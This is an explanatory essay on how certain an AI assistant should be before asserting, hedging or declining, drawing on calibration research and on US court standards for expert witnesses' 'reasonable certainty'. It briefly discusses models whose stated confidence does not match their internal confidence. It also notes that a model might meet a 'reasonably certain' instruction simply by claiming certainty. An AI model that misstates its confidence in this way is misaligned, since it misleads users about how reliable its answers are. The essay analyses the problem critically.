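# How certain an AI assistant should be before it asserts an answer

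## What it means to assert, hedge or decline

Doctors, tax advisers and expert witnesses regularly answer questions without being certain, and each has to decide how sure to be before stating a conclusion as fact. AI assistants now get many of the same questions, so their developers have to decide how probable an answer must be before the assistant gives it, and how the assistant should word it. Courts, professional bodies and philosophers have proposed rules for human speakers, but the rules conflict.

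Anyone who gets a question they cannot answer with certainty has three options:

- To assert is to state an answer without qualification: "The bridge opened in 1932."
- To hedge is to give an answer while signalling that it may be wrong: "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not certain."
- To decline is to give no answer for want of knowledge: "I don't know when it opened."

Declining is different from refusing on safety grounds. A model that withholds the recipe for a poison may know the recipe perfectly well.

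The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Assertion*, defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. A speaker who hedges puts forward the same proposition but takes less responsibility for it, as in "Jane left the party, I think" compared with "Jane left the party" (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020, *Hedged Assertion*). Some hedges indicate a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect", "if I'm not mistaken"), and others indicate a weak source of evidence ("apparently", "reportedly", "perhaps"). Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, argues that a hedge also changes what the hearer is entitled to believe on the speaker's word.

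Words of probability can hedge an answer or be part of what is asserted. Benton and van Elswyk note that "Jane probably left the party" is a hedge when the question was who left, and a plain assertion when the question was who *probably* left. By the same reasoning, "there is an 85% chance that it opened in 1932" hedges an answer about the year but asserts a probability. That probability can also be wrong, so a speaker who gives one is still responsible for getting it right.

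A speaker can also make a vaguer claim. In the Stanford entry's example, someone asked where John spends the summer replies "Somewhere in Canada". The reply implies, but doesn't state, that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada. Similarly, an assistant unsure that the answer is 1932 could assert "the early 1930s" with much more confidence. This is still an assertion, but a less useful one.

Research papers on language models call declining "abstention", but they often define the term to include some hedges. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines abstention as refraining from a *definitive* answer when the model cannot reliably resolve the question, so a tentative answer could qualify. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, uses a language model as a grader, instructed to count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention,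 along with "I don't know". The reply "I'm really not sure, maybe 1932" could therefore count as abstention even though it gives the user a date. A published abstention rate may include hedged answers like this one as well as declined questions.

Philosophers still debate whether a chatbot can assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find considerations on both sides and propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", modelled on the way assertion develops in people. The answer makes little difference to how certain an assistant should be before it asserts something. A chatbot may be unable to bear responsibility as a witness can, in which case half of van Elswyk's account does not apply to it. The other half still applies, because "it opened in 1932" and "I think it opened in 1932" give a user reason to believe different things.

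### Confidence, calibration and threshold

Confidence is the probability that a speaker or model assigns to its answer being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses essentially this definition. Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. Suppose an assistant works out answers to 100 questions, sixty with 90% confidence and forty with 60% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 54 of the sixty and 24 of the forty will be right.

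A threshold is the confidence above which a speaker may assert, or may answer at all. In an example with 100 questions, an assistant with an 80% threshold for asserting states 60 answers flatly, and six of those are wrong. If it also has a lower threshold of 50% for answering at all, it hedges on the other 40, and the user receives 24 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones, each with a warning. If it may not hedge, it declines all 40, which spares the user the 16 wrong answers but also withholds the 24 right ones. Its coverage (the share of questions it answers) is then 60%.

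A threshold is only as reliable as the confidence estimates it is applied to. If only 42 of the sixty "90%" answers are right, the flat assertions contain 18 errors instead of six, even though the threshold is the same. Researchers often measure this failure as expected calibration error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes this as the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. In the example, the difference is 20 percentage points for sixty answers and zero for the other forty, so the weighted average is 12 points.

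Besides being well calibrated, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that got 78 of 100 answers right and held every answer at 78% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It would assert every answer at a threshold of 75% and none at 80%. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

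### The speaker, the method and the listener

People who argue about how sure an expert should be are often talking about different quantities. One is the expert's confidence in a particular answer. Another is the reliability of the method behind it, meaning how often the method gives right results. A third is how certain the listener needs to be before acting.

A speaker's confidence, the reliability of the speaker's method, and the certainty a listener needs before acting can easily differ. A radiologist who reads a certain type of scan correctly 95 times in 100 may be much less sure about one blurred image, while an astrologer may have no doubts about a prediction despite using an unreliable method. A listener may reasonably bet a coffee on an answer that is far too uncertain to justify surgery, even though the speaker's confidence and method are the same in both cases.

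American federal courts give the three quantities to different people. An expert states an opinion, and a judge decides whether it is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. The federal rule on expert witnesses, *Rule 702* (2023) in the U.S. Code, requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not has a sufficient basis in fact and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges may consider the method's known or potential error rate, among other factors, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025). The jury then applies the standard of proof to the whole case. Jurors may accept or reject an expert's opinion and give it whatever weight they think it deserves, according to *2.14 Expert Opinion Testimony*, a model instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In most civil cases, they must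 decide on all the evidence whether a claim is "more probably true than not true", as the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof* puts it. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as the California Civil Jury Instructions note in *Obligation to Prove More Likely True Than Not True* (2023).

The judge and the jury both apply the standard "more likely than not", but the judge applies it to the reliability of the testimony and the jury to the truth of the claim. The official notes to Rule 702 stress that reliability is a less demanding requirement than correctness. A judge may admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other, because both may have used sound methods even though at most one of them is right.

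Neither use specifies how sure the expert must be. An expert might put the chance that a chemical caused an illness at 60%, and jurors who have also heard about the patient's other exposures might put it at 30% or 80%. Courts use a separate phrase for the expert, "reasonable certainty", which has no agreed numerical meaning.

An AI assistant's user usually can't rely on others to test an answer, as happens with expert testimony in a trial. No judge has examined the method beforehand, there may be no opposing expert or other evidence, and the user may act on the answer within a minute. The assistant's wording therefore has to show how reliable the answer is, which a trial would bring out by other means. This is one reason to be careful about copying a courtroom standard directly.

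### Where a model's confidence comes from

One can simply ask human experts how certain they are, but a language model's certainty can be looked for in three common places. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them.

A model will also reply when asked how confident it is, writing "85%" or "fairly sure" next to its answer. Researchers call this stated or verbalized confidence. For many deployed systems, it is the only measure of confidence that users can get.

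A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, the token probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the probability depends on the wording as well as the substance. For example, "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer but have different probabilities. Confidence is also harder to measure in models that reason at length before answering, because the probability gets close to its maximum once the model has put its answer into words. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) dealt with this by cutting the reasoning off at 90% of its length and taking the probabilities at that point.

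The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its sampling, and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 replies give 1932, agreement is 85%. For longer replies, a second model can first group those that mean the same thing.

These measures often disagree. Zhang and colleagues had 30 open models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and, on eight tasks with fixed answer options, compared the ratings with token probabilities. At the level of individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This is partly because the ratings bunch together. If a model rates nearly every answer 8 or 10, its ratings cannot distinguish good answers from doubtful ones.

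Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models and changed only the text before each answer. The answers' average token probability was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which included a request for a best guess and a probability. Anyone applying an 80% threshold to such numbers would need to know which prompt they came from.

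A model can repeat a mistake, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the question runs, and in 48% of those the favoured answer was wrong. Newer models may well do better on the same questions, but in any model a shared misconception or a habit of picking a certain option can produce agreement, just as knowledge can.

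Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, token probabilities corrected for calibration separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in words. One possible explanation is that models represent how likely they are to be correct separately from how confident they say they are, as experiments in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest.

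A model is badly calibrated if its confidence does not match how often it is right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls a model unfaithful if its words do not match its internal confidence. A model with an internal confidence of 60% that writes "definitely 1932" is unfaithful even when the year is correct. A model that has an internal confidence of 99%, says so, and is right only 70% of the time is faithful but badly calibrated. Training a model to report its internal confidence honestly would fix unfaithfulness but not bad calibration.

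### The bridge and the medicines

Two cases help compare the views on where the threshold lies. In one, a user asks what year a bridge opened, and the assistant is 85% sure it was 1932. In the other, a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant is 85% sure they are.

If the 85% is well calibrated in both cases, by any measure, then 85 of every 100 answers the assistant holds with that confidence are right. The assistant is equally reliable in both cases, but the harm from a wrong answer differs. A wrong year might spoil a quiz or a school essay, and the user can look it up, whereas a wrong reassurance about the medicines might put someone in hospital. Declining to answer the question about medicines can also cause harm, because the user may skip a dose they need or take both medicines anyway instead of calling a pharmacist.

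Each view must specify whether the assistant should assert, hedge or decline in each case. If confidence alone decides, the assistant has to give the same kind of reply about the bridge and the medicines. If the two cases call for different replies, proponents have to identify what else counts and explain how an assistant can consider it when it often knows little about the person asking.

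## How sure an expert witness must be

American courts apply two standards for how sure an expert witness must be. Under the stricter one, experts must hold their opinions with "reasonable certainty", and thinking something probable is not enough. Under the looser one, an expert only has to think the opinion more likely true than false, because a civil jury has to find no more than that. Neither standard changes with the subject or with the harm a mistake would do. Many courts say "reasonable certainty" but apply the looser standard, so a witness can learn very little from the phrase alone.

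### A lawyer's question

"Reasonable certainty" began as a way for lawyers to word a question. The National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016), traced the scientific version to *Herbst v. Levy*, a 1935 Illinois case about a capsized boat. According to the NIJ Journal's *The History of "Reasonable Degree of Certainty"* (2018), a lawyer described the boat's speed, the number of passengers and the state of the water to the plaintiffs' expert, Fred Ludolph. The lawyer then asked, in words the court had not demanded, whether Ludolph could determine "with reasonable scientific certainty" why the boat had capsized.

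The medical version is somewhat older. *The Unreasonably Uncertain Risks of "Reasonable Medical Certainty" in Child Abuse Cases* (Johnston-Walsh, Russell and colleagues, 2018) follows the legal scholar Jeff Lewin in tracing it to two Illinois rules. One required reasonable certainty before a doctor's forecast of future injuries could count towards damages. The other stopped doctors from stating definitively what had caused an existing injury. By 1913 Illinois lawyers were wording their questions about causes to satisfy both rules, and in 1916 a judge used the phrase "reasonable certainty" in an opinion in that setting. If Lewin is right, the phrase came from an attempt to reconcile the two rules, and nobody had worked out how sure a doctor should be.

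The phrase then spread by imitation. In 1935 Irving Goldstein published a popular manual for trial lawyers that used the phrase in its sample questions but did not define it. Two years later, in *Shell Petroleum*, an Illinois court gave the phrase legal force. It found the evidence for a worker's award insufficient because the doctor had not testified to "any reasonable medical certainty" that a blow on the head caused the man's breakdown. The court did not define the phrase either. Johnston-Walsh and colleagues report that by the 1960s judges in all but two states had used it in their opinions.

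In *Twin City Plaza* (1969), a federal appeals court linked reasonable certainty to the admissibility of scientific evidence in general. It wrote that judges should generally admit an answer from a suitably trained witness who bases it on "what he believes to be reasonable scientific or engineering certainty". Under this wording, the witness judges what counts as reasonable certainty. The court also did not intend to keep out every shaky opinion. In the next sentence, which the NIJ Journal also reprints, it predicted that weaker opinions would face harsher cross-examination and persuade juries less.

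### Griffin's shoulder

Pennsylvania's courts have taken the word "certainty" more seriously than most. The best-known example is *Griffin v. UPMC* (2008), a malpractice case that Judge Bender and two colleagues decided on the Superior Court, one of the state's appeals courts.

Rita Griffin had bowel surgery at UPMC Braddock Hospital in August 2003. Early the next morning she was confused and agitated, and by about eight o'clock she was complaining of pain in her right shoulder. She had a fracture and a dislocation, which took four operations to treat. She could not remember how it had happened. She sued the hospital, arguing that such an injury could not have happened unless the staff had been negligent.

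Her expert, the orthopaedic surgeon Kevin Speer, ruled out thrashing about in bed, hitting the bed rail and falling onto an outstretched arm, because only great force produces this kind of injury. Two explanations remained. A violent seizure can tear a shoulder out of its socket, and a seizure would not have been the staff's fault. Staff trying to hold down a struggling patient could also have done it, and that much force would have been negligent. The records supported neither explanation, and Speer thought restraint was the one with "the least void of evidence". On cross-examination he put restraint at 51% and seizure at 49%. He also admitted that his first report, in 2004, had named a seizure as the most likely cause. He had changed his mind without receiving any new information.

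The hospital's expert testified to a reasonable degree of medical certainty that a seizure had caused the injury. The jury still found for Griffin and awarded her $2,277,131. On appeal, the Superior Court reversed the judgment and told the trial court to enter judgment for the hospital.

The court started from the rule that a malpractice plaintiff needs an expert who will say, to a reasonable degree of medical certainty, that negligence caused the harm. Speer had used those words, but the judges concluded from his testimony as a whole that he believed only that restraint was a slightly more probable cause than a seizure. They treated this as equivalent to "more likely than not", which the court had found insufficient in an earlier case. Without Speer's testimony, Griffin had no competent evidence of what had caused her injury, so the jury had no basis for a verdict. In a footnote, Bender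 suggested that Speer may have confused the certainty the law requires of an expert with the plaintiff's burden of proof.

The judges also faulted the trial judge for letting jurors infer negligence from the injury alone. The law allows that inference when an accident doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence and the evidence sufficiently rules out other causes. Griffin's own expert had given a cause other than negligence a 49% chance, so the jurors would have had to guess at the cause.

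*Griffin* is a poor test of the 51% question because Speer had no record to rely on and had reversed his opinion. A judge in any state might have doubted that he used a reliable method to reach his numbers. The cases that Bender cited help show how high Pennsylvania's threshold is.

### "Very highly probable"

In those cases, expert testimony fell short even with much stronger wording than "51%". In *Hoffman* (1995), the expert said that negligent treatment had "in all likelihood" delayed a patient's medication. In *Corrado* (2001), the expert said that the defendant "more likely than not" fell below the standard of care. *Eaddy* (1997) lists wordings that fall short, from "possibly" and "could have" up to "very highly probable", and later judges have often repeated the list.

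Yet Pennsylvania requires no special words. The state's supreme court held in *Spotz* (2000) that judges must look at the substance of the testimony, and in *Vicari* (2007) the Superior Court accepted an expert who had never used the formula. She had said, among other things, that the patient "absolutely" should have seen a cancer specialist. An expert can therefore pass without the formula, or use it and still fail, as Speer did. The judges seem to want experts to assert their conclusions. In an earlier case, *Menarde* (1954), the court required the expert to testify that the condition came from the alleged cause, not that it "probably" did, so a hedged opinion doesn't count even when the probability behind it is high.

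The state's supreme court gave its reason in *McMahon v. Young* (1971), a case about a car accident. Helen McMahon's doctor had testified that the collision "probably" caused the arthritis in her neck, and the jury had awarded her $20,000. Justice O'Brien ordered a new trial and said the issue was not just semantic. Jurors who believe an expert can find as fact whatever the expert has told them. If the expert says only that the accident "probably" caused the condition, they can find only that it probably did, and O'Brien held that this was not enough for damages. He accepted that perhaps nothing in medicine is absolutely certain, but he reasoned that doctors act on their opinions every day, and that a jury can't base a legal judgment on the opinion of a doctor who isn't sure enough to make a medical one.

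The last part of this argument is more persuasive, because a doctor who would not rely on an opinion in the clinic should hardly offer it in court. The earlier part conflicts with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", since a juror who fully believed McMahon's doctor would have found exactly what that standard requires. O'Brien should have explained in his opinion why "probably" was not enough for the jury.

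Pennsylvania's judges have kept the rule but apply it with some flexibility. In *Rolon v. Davies*, Judge Stabile (2020) considered the testimony of David Campbell, a Boston doctor who said that a surgeon should have looked for a blood clot in a patient's pelvis. Campbell told the court that "reasonable degree of medical certainty" and "more likely than not" meant the same to him, and he used whichever phrase the lawyers asked for. A trial judge had thrown out the claim against the surgeon for this reason. Stabile and his colleagues revived the claim because Campbell had explained his reasoning in detail and had also said, "I'm quite certain my opinions are correct."

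In the same answer, Campbell said he did not know the definition of the formula. He succeeded where Speer had failed partly because he had better evidence, but also because he expressed conviction, whereas Speer gave a number. Such a rule gives experts a reason not to quantify their doubts.

### As sure as the verdict requires

The main challenge to the stricter rule came from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It publishes "restatements" of American law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 28 of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* requires the plaintiff to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. In May 2007 the institute's members approved comment e to that section, which rejects any need for experts to speak of reasonable medical or scientific certainty, according to the New York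 Personal Injury Law Blog's *Is Medical Testimony Getting A New Standard?* (2007).

Comment e argues mainly from consistency. If "reasonable certainty" means more than "more likely than not", a court sets a higher standard for letting the jury hear a piece of evidence than for letting the plaintiff win the whole case, which the comment calls a "troubling inconsistency". Its drafters added that an expert's certainty does not guarantee that the expert is qualified, investigated properly or reasoned well. They proposed holding experts to the same standard as the parties, with questioning by both sides to show how sure a witness is and to expose speculation.

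Michael Green and Larry Stewart made a more practical complaint in a 2010 article promoting the new Restatement to plaintiffs' lawyers. They wrote that doctors and scientists have no standard called "reasonable certainty", so the phrase comes to mean whatever the hiring lawyer tells the expert it means. Campbell described relying on the lawyer's definition when he testified in *Rolon* years later.

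Many courts had already reached the institute's result by keeping the formula and reading it as "more likely than not". A federal appeals court relied on a legal dictionary to do so in *Burke v. Town of Walpole* (2005), a case about a bite mark. In 2010, Judge John W. Brown of Virginia ruled on a doctor's recorded testimony. The lawyers had asked for some opinions "within a reasonable degree of medical certainty" and for others as "more likely than not". Brown admitted them all because the lawyers and the doctor had treated the phrases as synonyms. He noted that a Virginia appeals court had found "no precise meaning" in the formula. He also recalled a Virginia case from the year before, in which a lawyer asked a doctor to give only opinions that he held within a reasonable degree of medical probability. The doctor replied, "Fifty-one percent," the same figure that had cost Rita Griffin more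 than two million dollars, and apparently neither side objected.

Trial lawyers can exploit the difference between what judges and doctors understand by "a reasonable degree of medical certainty". Chiodo (2024), a physician and attorney writing for defence lawyers in Michigan, says in *To a Reasonable Degree of Medical Certainty* that the phrase "merely means more likely than not" but that doctors never encounter it in their training. He advises lawyers to let the opposing expert agree that an opinion meets the standard, and then to ask what the standard is. In his experience, the expert rarely has a clear answer.

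### One witness and the whole case

Lawyers who defend companies against injury claims opposed the institute's proposal. James Beck and Mark Herrmann published a critique of it in 2007, and their Drug and Device Law Blog later noted that the institute had tentatively adopted it over "vocal objections", at least from Beck. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman argued for the traditional rule at length in *More Uncertainty About Reasonable Degree of Medical Certainty* (2010), and again in *Diluting “Reasonable Degree of Medical Certainty”*.

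Schachtman thinks the inconsistency is only apparent, because one standard applies to how sure a witness is of an opinion and the other to how strong all of a party's evidence is together. He points to criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but a pathologist may testify about the cause of death without being that sure. If experts had to match the burden of proof, courts would have to exclude many such witnesses.

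He is right that the two quantities differ, and his example is a good objection to a rule that experts must always match the burden of proof. But it doesn't answer the institute's main objection in comment e, which was to a threshold for the witness that is *higher* than the burden on the case. In a criminal trial the witness's threshold is lower, which isn't odd because other evidence can supply the rest of the proof.

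The distinction is also a problem for the stricter rule. If the burden falls on the evidence as a whole, a single witness should be able to help meet it without meeting it alone. An expert who thinks there is a 45% chance that a chemical caused an illness may be useful to a jury that has also heard about a workplace test the expert never saw. The two measures are close when the expert is the only evidence on a point, as in *Griffin*, where Speer's 51% was more or less the plaintiff's whole case on causation. Even then, it is hard to see why that figure should have had to exceed what the whole case required.

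Schachtman's better argument is that when an expert is 51% sure, the probability is often lower for the jury, because experts usually assume certain facts and jurors may doubt those facts or the expert's honesty. Suppose an expert is 51% sure that a chemical caused an illness, assuming that the patient handled it for ten years, and the jurors are 90% sure about the ten years. If the chemical could not have caused the illness otherwise, the overall probability is 0.51 × 0.90, or about 46%, so the plaintiff should lose.

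This shows that a plaintiff who relies on one expert needs that expert to be more than barely convinced, but not that the expert must be nearly certain. In the example, an expert who was 56% sure would be enough. If the jurors were only 75% sure of the facts, the expert would have to be about 67% sure. An expert who thought the cause "very highly probable" would easily exceed either figure but would not meet Pennsylvania's standard. If the evidence adds up to less than 50%, the plaintiff loses under the ordinary burden of proof, even without a separate rule about the expert's certainty.

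Some of the dispute comes from courts using one rule to decide both whether expert testimony is admissible and whether the evidence is sufficient. In *McMahon* the doctor's uncertainty made his testimony incompetent as evidence, while in *Griffin* uncertainty left the plaintiff with too little evidence to win. Green and Sanders, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, blame much of the confusion over expert testimony on the unresolved relationship between admissibility and sufficiency. The institute's own draft describes the two as usually separate questions under different legal standards, which supports Schachtman's position. Comment e would arguably have been clearer if it had let the jury weigh the expert's certainty instead of applying the jury's standard to the expert.

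Schachtman also objects that comment e relies on cross-examination to identify speculative opinions, when the jury has already heard them. This is less of a problem when lawyers question the expert before trial. Speer testified on video, and Judge Brown had a full transcript of the doctor's testimony, including the cross-examination, when he ruled.

#### Do both sides' experts have to be certain?

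Schachtman claims that the certainty requirement applies to experts on both sides, which is easy to check. It should if the rule is about the quality of a professional's judgment, but a rule about the burden of proof should apply mainly to plaintiffs, because defendants usually don't have to prove anything.

In Pennsylvania, the rule has not applied equally to plaintiffs and defendants. The Superior Court held in *Neal v. Lu* (1987) that a defence medical expert can give an opinion without reasonable certainty. In a later case in the same court, *Jacobs v. Chatwani*, Judge McEwen accepted this as settled law but called it a "double standard". He also noted that *Neal* was unusual because the expert was the defendant himself, and that the state's supreme court had not yet ruled on the question.

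California reached the same position in 2022. In *Kline v. Zimmer, Inc.*, a case about a hip replacement, the trial judge had excluded the defence's medical opinions because the expert rated no alternative cause more than 50% likely. The appeals court reversed the ruling, reasoning that the manufacturer didn't have to show what had caused the injuries. Boranian (2022), writing on the same blog as Beck and Herrmann, welcomed the decision, arguing that the plaintiff has to make out a case and the defendant has no comparable burden. By then, according to Mondaq's *California Appellate Court Permits Defense Expert Testimony Regarding Causation*, courts in Florida, Nevada, Wisconsin, Kentucky and New Hampshire had also applied a lower standard to defence experts who only disputed the plaintiff's case.

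The arithmetic supports the exemption. Suppose the chance that an operation caused an injury is 45%, against 30% for an old disease and 25% for a fall. No honest expert could call the disease or the fall the probable cause, but the plaintiff has not shown that the operation was the probable cause either. A jury that could not hear about the disease and the fall might well blame the operation. Plaintiffs' lawyers object that the exemption lets experts offer guesses. *Evidence Code 801.1* (Glassman and O'Hanlon, 2025) gives the example of a defence neurologist who attributes a plaintiff's symptoms to an earlier cognitive disorder that appears nowhere in her records.

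California's legislature sided with the plaintiffs in a new section of the state's Evidence Code. A defence expert who proposes an alternative cause must now hold that opinion to a reasonable medical probability, as Proskauer explains in *New California Evidentiary Standard Makes Admitting Defense Expert Testimony More Challenging*. The expert may still testify that the plaintiff's explanation does not meet that standard, and say why.

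Schachtman's claim wrongly describes the law in several states, including Pennsylvania. Courts that exempt the defence from the certainty requirement treat the expert's certainty as part of the plaintiff's burden of proof, a link he denies.

#### Sure enough to act on

Schachtman's remaining defence of the formula is that experts can apply it without percentages. He argues that few experts can tell an opinion that is 50.1% likely from one that is 50% likely, and most can't put a number on their certainty, but professionals do recognise when an opinion is too weak to act on in their work. On this reading, "reasonable certainty" means sure enough to rely on in practice, much as O'Brien said in *McMahon*.

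How sure a doctor must be before acting depends on the action. This is a problem for the most attractive version of the stricter view, which would give the phrase some content by reading it as "sure enough to act". In *Rolon*, Campbell testified that symptoms are a poor guide to whether a patient has a clot, and that a doctor who merely suspects one must investigate fully, because patients die otherwise. A suspicion is enough to order a scan, but few doctors would operate on suspicion alone. "Sure enough to act" therefore doesn't name a single level of confidence, even within one specialty.

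### Where the states stand

Most of the states with clear evidence either read the formula as "more likely than not" or accept "probability" in place of "certainty". Pennsylvania is the clearest exception. Kansas appears to be another, though for it Schachtman cites a 1984 federal decision applying the state's law. The court held that a statistical probability above 50% did not amount to reasonable certainty.

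| State | What the expert must hold or say | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | More than "more likely than not", but no set words | *Griffin* (2008), *Rolon* (2020) |
| Kansas | More than a bare statistical probability | Federal court, 1984 |
| California | "Reasonable medical probability", meaning more likely than not | *Kline* (2022), later statute on defence experts |
| Virginia | More likely than not, at least in workers' compensation | Appeals courts; Judge Brown (2010) |
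| Massachusetts | More likely than not | Campbell's account in *Rolon* |
| Michigan | More likely than not | Chiodo (2024) |
| New York | "Reasonable degree of medical probability" is sufficient | Appeals court, 2015 |
| Maryland | "Reasonable degree of medical probability" | State court opinion |
| Delaware | "Probability or certainty", stated without equivocation | Superior Court |
| Hawaii | No formula, but judges may exclude speculation | *DeLeon* (2014) |
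| Nebraska | No set words | *Johnson* (2015) |

The entries are not equally well supported. Those for Massachusetts and Michigan rest on what practitioners say about their own states. The New York Appellate Digest's *“To a Reasonable Degree of Medical Probability” Properly States the Standard* (2015) reports a ruling that approves a wording but gives no number. In Delaware, a court dismissed an expert's equivocal testimony as speculation, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Experts in Defense*, so a doctor there may need to sound sure even though the test mentions probability. Federal courts applying federal evidence rules don't require the phrase, but state law can still decide the outcome. Alston & Bird's *Colin Kelly Offers Law360 a Tip on Preparing Expert Witnesses* (2015) describes a drug-injury suit in which the defendant argued that the 51% given by the plaintiff's expert was too low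 under state law. A federal appeals court then upheld the suit's dismissal in 2015.

### What each rule would have an assistant do

In both test cases, the bridge and the medicines, the assistant is 85% sure of its answer. The "more likely than not" standard lets it answer both questions, since 85% is well above 50%. But the standard would also let it answer when it is only 51% sure, and nearly half of those answers would be wrong.

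Comment e lets experts give a 51% opinion, but it does not tell them to state it flatly. Its drafters expected lawyers to question the expert until the jury knew how strong the opinion was. A user who reads "Yes, you can take them together" has no lawyer to question the assistant, and can't tell whether it was 51% or 99% sure. Applied fairly to an assistant, the rule would let it answer when it is more than 50% sure, provided that its wording shows how sure it is. It would then say "probably 1932" and "probably safe". The rule sets a threshold for answering, but not for leaving out the "probably".

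Pennsylvania's rule requires experts to state their opinions without a "probably". An expert who told a court there that something was 85% likely would probably fail this test, as "very highly probable" does. Since a hedged opinion has no value under that rule, an assistant following it would have to decline both questions. Declining the bridge question seems absurd, because a user is plainly better off with "probably 1932" than with no answer. Declining the medicines question is easier to defend, although the user then has to find a pharmacist or guess.

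Even this reading of the Pennsylvania rule is uncertain, because the courts have never said what probability is high enough. Slides on the Department of Justice's website list 46%, 50%, 72.8% and 95% under "reasonable degree", with a note that there is no agreement within or across disciplines. An assistant that is 85% sure meets the first three thresholds but not the last. A developer who instructs a model to assert only what it is "reasonably certain" of therefore leaves the model to choose the threshold. Like Campbell, the model might also satisfy the instruction by saying that it is quite certain.

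Setting a numerical threshold would fix part of this, but the assistant would still have to treat the bridge and the medicines alike. It would assert both answers at a threshold of 80% and neither at 90%.

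## Reporting the method and its error rate instead of certainty

Some forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers think an expert's personal certainty is irrelevant, so they would set no threshold for it. They think the expert should report a finding, what it is based on, how uncertain it is and what it cannot show, and the judge and jury should then decide how much weight to give it.

The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department until 2017, made the best-known case for this view. On 22 March 2016 its members voted on two documents about "reasonable scientific certainty", one giving their views and the other asking the Attorney General to act on them. Both passed with 86% in favour, 7% against and 7% abstaining.

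### Four objections to the phrase

The commission complained that scientists have no common definition of "reasonable" certainty, even within a single discipline, so its meaning is "idiosyncratic to the witness". Suppose two dentists both think it 70% likely that a suspect left a bite mark. If only one of them calls that reasonable certainty, jurors will think they disagree about the bite.

When the commission invited public comments, one forensic practitioner proposed solving this problem by keeping the phrase but defining it uniformly for jurors. The subcommittee rejected the idea because it considered the phrase misleading and "devoid of scientific content". The objection was reasonable. If a judge defined "reasonable certainty" as anything above 50%, jurors would have to remember that "certainty" could mean only slightly better than a coin toss. It would be simpler for the witness to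 give the number.

The members also objected to the word "scientific", which makes an opinion sound as rigorous and reproducible as scientific research even if no one has tested the method behind it. An examiner comparing hairs by eye could claim "scientific certainty" just as a DNA analyst could. This was a serious problem in forensic science because, according to a 2009 report quoted by Epstein (2018) in *The National Commission on Forensic Science*, only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Epstein also describes a study of the first 28 people whom DNA evidence cleared after a conviction. In many of those cases, experts had convinced juries that older analyses of blood or hair were reliable enough to implicate the defendant.

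The commission also worried that jurors would confuse "reasonable certainty" with proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". It discussed *Burke*, the bite-mark case in which a federal appeals court read the phrase as "more likely than not". The court assumed that the magistrate deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant knew what lawyers mean by the phrase. The commission doubted that jurors would know, and thought they were more likely to take it to mean "95% certain" or even "beyond a reasonable doubt". If so, a witness who meant 51% could persuade a jury that the prosecution had proved its case. But the commission offered no evidence about how jurors understand the phrase, which experiments with mock jurors could test.

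The last objection concerns testimony that contains a probability. An expert may state with "reasonable scientific certainty" that a fibre "probably" came from the defendant's coat. A statistician could make sense of this, because one can be sure of a calculation whose result is a probability. But a juror can't tell whether "certainty" describes the calculation or the link to the coat. Defining "reasonable" wouldn't help, because the sentence expresses two degrees of confidence without making clear what either applies to.

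### What the Justice Department did

Eighteen individuals and groups commented on the draft recommendation, and eleven supported it fully, including the Ohio public defender's office, an association of criminal defence lawyers and a statistician writing for a section of the Royal Statistical Society. Two others, at least one of them a fingerprint examiner, would support it only if the commission supplied replacement wording. The subcommittee answered that a phrase with no defined meaning needs no substitute. That is logically fair, but examiners still need something to say when they testify. The commission admitted in its views document that abandoning the phrase was "a first step and an incomplete one".

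The commission asked the Attorney General to stop federal prosecutors and laboratories from using the phrase unless a judge insisted on it, and to have prosecutors argue in court that it is unnecessary and misleading. Ted Hunt, one of the commenters, had called it inappropriate for an Attorney General to direct lawyers to argue this. On 6 September 2016 the department told its laboratories to make sure examiners did not use the phrase in reports or testimony, and told prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it. The response, as the commission summarised it, did not tell prosecutors to argue against the phrase.

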